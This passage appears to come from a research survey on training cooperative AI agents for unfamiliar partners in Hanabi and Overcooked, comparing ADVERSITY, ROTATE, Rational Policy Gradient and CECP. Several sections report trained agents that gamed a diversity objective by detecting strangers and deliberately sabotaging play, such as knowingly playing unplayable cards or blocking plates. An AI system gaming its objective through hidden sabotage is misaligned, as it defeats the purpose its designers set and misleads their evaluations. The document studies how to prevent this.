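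Cui and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in Hanabi. They trained new agents to score well with themselves but badly with an existing agent, hoping to discover different conventions. The new agents scored almost 24 with themselves and essentially 0 with the existing agent. But they got the low score by detecting an unfamiliar partner and then ruining the game, for example by playing cards they knew to be unplayable.

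Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, makes unfamiliar partners hard to detect during training. At each move, the algorithm randomly treats the partner as either the new agent or the existing one. If it picks the existing agent, it reinterprets the whole game so far as if that agent had been playing, and it reverses the reward. The new agent cannot tell from the history which case applies, so it cannot play badly only with unfamiliar partners. The algorithm also begins by interpreting past moves as if a random player had made them, which prevents private codes from forming. It lowers the chance of picking the existing agent in stages, from 25% to zero.

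The researchers tried both methods with four existing agents and trained three new agents for each. The existing agents were the ones that prefer rank or colour hints, the one that imitates human players, and OBL, which was trained to avoid private codes. Each cell shows the simple method's result first, then ADVERSITY's.

| Existing agent | Score between separately trained new agents | Knowingly unplayable cards per game with the existing agent |
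|---|---|---|
| Prefers rank hints | 0.6 / 24.1 | 2.36 / 0.06 |
| Prefers colour hints | 1.4 / 10.9 | 1.14 / 0.10 |
| Imitates people | 6.2 / 21.4 | 2.17 / 0.05 |
| OBL | 3.4 / 8.3 | 2.04 / 0.09 |

ADVERSITY's agents scored about 24 when playing with themselves and between 1.9 and 9.1 with the agents they were meant to differ from. The low scores came from real differences in convention. For example, when the existing agent preferred rank hints, the new agents learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards. The new agents played unplayable cards about as rarely as ordinary agents do by mistake.

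ADVERSITY works only in games where players take turns and see each other's moves. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, adds that the reinterpretation would fail in its own test games, because strangers can create situations that never arise between familiar partners. CoMeDi instead trains partners from a mix of situations that arise when they play with copies of themselves and with strangers.

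### ROTATE

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, address sabotage by judging the partner at every point in the game as well as at the start. Their method trains a new partner to maximise

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[R(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}[R(s)]+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[V^{*}(s)]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}[V^{*}(s)]$$

*R*(*s*) is the learner's regret from situation *s* onwards, and *V*\*(*s*) is the best score anyone could still achieve with this partner. The subscripts show whether each average covers situations reached with the learner or with the partner's best teammate. The terms weighted by λ₁ and λ₂ reward the partner for staying useful.

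In the ten-round game, average regret over both kinds of situation is 10 for the partner that quits and 1 for the tolerant partner. After the mismatch, nobody can score with the partner that quits, so its average *V*\* in games with the learner is 10, while the tolerant partner's is 55. Both average 55 with their best teammate. With both weights set to 1, the objective is 10 + 10 + 10 + 55 = 85 for the partner that quits and 1 + 1 + 55 + 55 = 112 for the tolerant one. If the objective counted only regret and usefulness from the start of the game, the partner that quits would have the higher total whatever the weight, because both partners could score 100 from there.

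Wang and colleagues also tested this in a five-round game where pressing a sabotage button loses a point and ends the game. Partners trained only on regret measured from the start of the game were almost certain to press it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partner almost never pressed it.

ROTATE keeps every partner it has generated and trains the learner with partners picked at random from this collection. Without the collection, the learner did worse on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because it forgot old conventions while learning new ones.

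All methods trained for the same number of steps and were tested with 9 to 13 unfamiliar simulated partners per task. The full method had the highest average score in four of five Overcooked kitchens and in an apple-collecting game. The exception was again the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where training with partners that minimised the score worked best. A cook can make soup alone there, so it can still learn with a useless partner. This training came last in Forced Coordination and the apple game, where players need each other to score.

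### Rational Policy Gradient

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adversary with a general rule. Its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a teammate might play. In the one-round game, A is the best response to a teammate that chooses A, and B is the best response to one that chooses B. Quitting is never a best response, so the rule forbids it. The adversary must then choose A or B to minimise the score. The learner's best strategy is to choose A with probability 4/9, which guarantees an average score of about 4.4.

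A program cannot easily check this rule against every possible teammate, so Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary trains with its manipulator in a separate copy of the game, where its only goal is to score as highly as possible. The manipulator acts so that the adversary learns behaviour that will cause trouble for the learner in the real game.

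For example, suppose the learner always walks clockwise and the manipulator walks counterclockwise. The adversary learns to walk counterclockwise too, because it and the manipulator make the most soup that way. When the adversary is then paired with the learner, they block each other, even though the adversary was never trained to fail.

The manipulator works out its effect on the adversary through opponent shaping, which follows gradients through another agent's training update:

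$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha_1\nabla_{\theta}U(\theta,\theta^{M})\qquad\quad \theta^{M}\leftarrow\theta^{M}+\alpha_2\nabla_{\theta^{M}}O(\theta')$$

Here θ stands for the adversary's parameters, θ^M for the manipulator's, *U* for their shared score and *O* for the adversarial objective, such as a low score for the learner. The constants α₁ and α₂ set the step sizes. The first update estimates the adversary's parameters after its next learning step, and the second changes the manipulator so that those parameters better achieve *O*. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators.

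The rule still allows some saboteurs. For example, the partner that quits after a mismatch in the ten-round game satisfies it, because quitting is never triggered by a teammate that always plays A, and the partner is a best response to that teammate. Wang and colleagues make the same objection. In practice, RPG also trains the adversary a little to score well with the agents it will meet, which should discourage this behaviour. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training reaches policies that satisfy the rule.

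### What RPG achieved in each game

In small payoff games where ordinary adversarial training oscillates, RPG can settle on mixed strategies, but only if the manipulator looks several training updates ahead.

The researchers also used STORM, a grid game in which two agents collect red and green coins and score when they present the same colour. In this version, the agents could not see each other's positions. The table shows the average reward of agents under three attacks:

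| How the agent trained | Attack free to sabotage | RPG attack that minimises the score | RPG attack that maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a score-minimising partner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with RPG | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a regret-maximising partner, with RPG | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attack reduced every agent's score to zero, so its results did not show how the agents differed. The regret attack showed a weakness in agents trained by self-play, and training with RPG largely removed it. That weakness did not show up under the score-minimising RPG attack, so a good result against one attack was again poor evidence of robustness.

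In Overcooked's Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of agents to have different conventions:

| Method | Score with a copy | Score with the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against sabotage | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| RPG | 240 | 240 |

When the agents in the first two rows met a stranger, they stood in front of the plates so that nobody could serve soup. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of different conventions. RPG's agents cooperated fully with each other.

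Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little real variety. But when they attacked a self-play agent, they found a cooperative partner that walked the opposite way and cut the score from 240 to 4.6. The two results are compatible if RPG's agents learned to walk in either direction.

The RPG agents also worked almost perfectly with every partner tested in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, separately trained RPG agents cooperated much better than self-play agents. In simplified versions of Hanabi, self-play agents cooperated much better with one another when training encouraged more random behaviour. A simple change to self-play may therefore provide some of the improvement that researchers seek from an adversary.

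None of these experiments included human partners. Training for variety with RPG took about six times as long as self-play because it adds agents and calculates gradients through their updates.

### More kitchens instead of an adversary

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train agents without an adversary. They count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, almost all of which vary only the partners. Their method, CECP, also varies the kitchen. It trains six self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. A new learner then trains with these fixed partners across many kitchens. The learner also has to predict what will happen next in the game, which is difficult without anticipating the partner's moves.

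The learner adapts to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the learner is holding an onion and can take it to either of two pots. With a well-trained partner, it uses the nearer pot and relies on the partner to help fill it. With a less trained partner, it uses the other pot, where it can complete a soup by itself.

Seventy-three people played with CECP and five other agents, including FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than all five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained specifically for them. Players also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

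The range of kitchens and the prediction task probably both contributed to this result. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's scores with separately trained agents. Partner variety alone does not explain the result, because CECP's partners were less varied than CoMeDi's (0.299 compared with 0.429) on Zhang and colleagues' measure, which compares what partners do in the same situation.

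Two of the researchers behind CECP also worked on GOAT, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two methods. CECP trained each agent for 3 billion steps, while GOAT trained its learner for 100 million after its generative model was ready, so a direct comparison would need to account for this difference. The comparison between GOAT and GAMMA remains the best evidence on adversarial choice because both methods draw partners from the same source. A similar test for CECP would compare an adversary's choice of partners and kitchens with random choice.

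### Simulated partners and real people

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often test agents with a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. Results with the proxy can be misleading. With the proxy, GOAT clearly beat GAMMA and MEP in both kitchens, but with people it beat them in only one. A person can notice that a plan is failing and try another, but a network that copies recorded moves may not. The proxy is still useful for rough comparisons. CECP, for example, came first with both the proxy and people.

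*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people in one-minute rounds and found that scores were generally lower than with AI partners, which it attributes to differences in the players' experience. ROTATE's and RPG's results with AI partners are therefore weaker evidence about cooperation with people, although they show that an agent can handle unfamiliar conventions.

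The studies with people have limits too. Players in the GOAT and CECP experiments had short sessions with each agent in at most two kitchens, and mistakes only reduced how much soup they served. A high score does not mean people like working with an agent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that people often dislike or distrust AI partners. Players found GOAT about as frustrating as the other agents, even though it scored higher on Multi-Strategy Counter.
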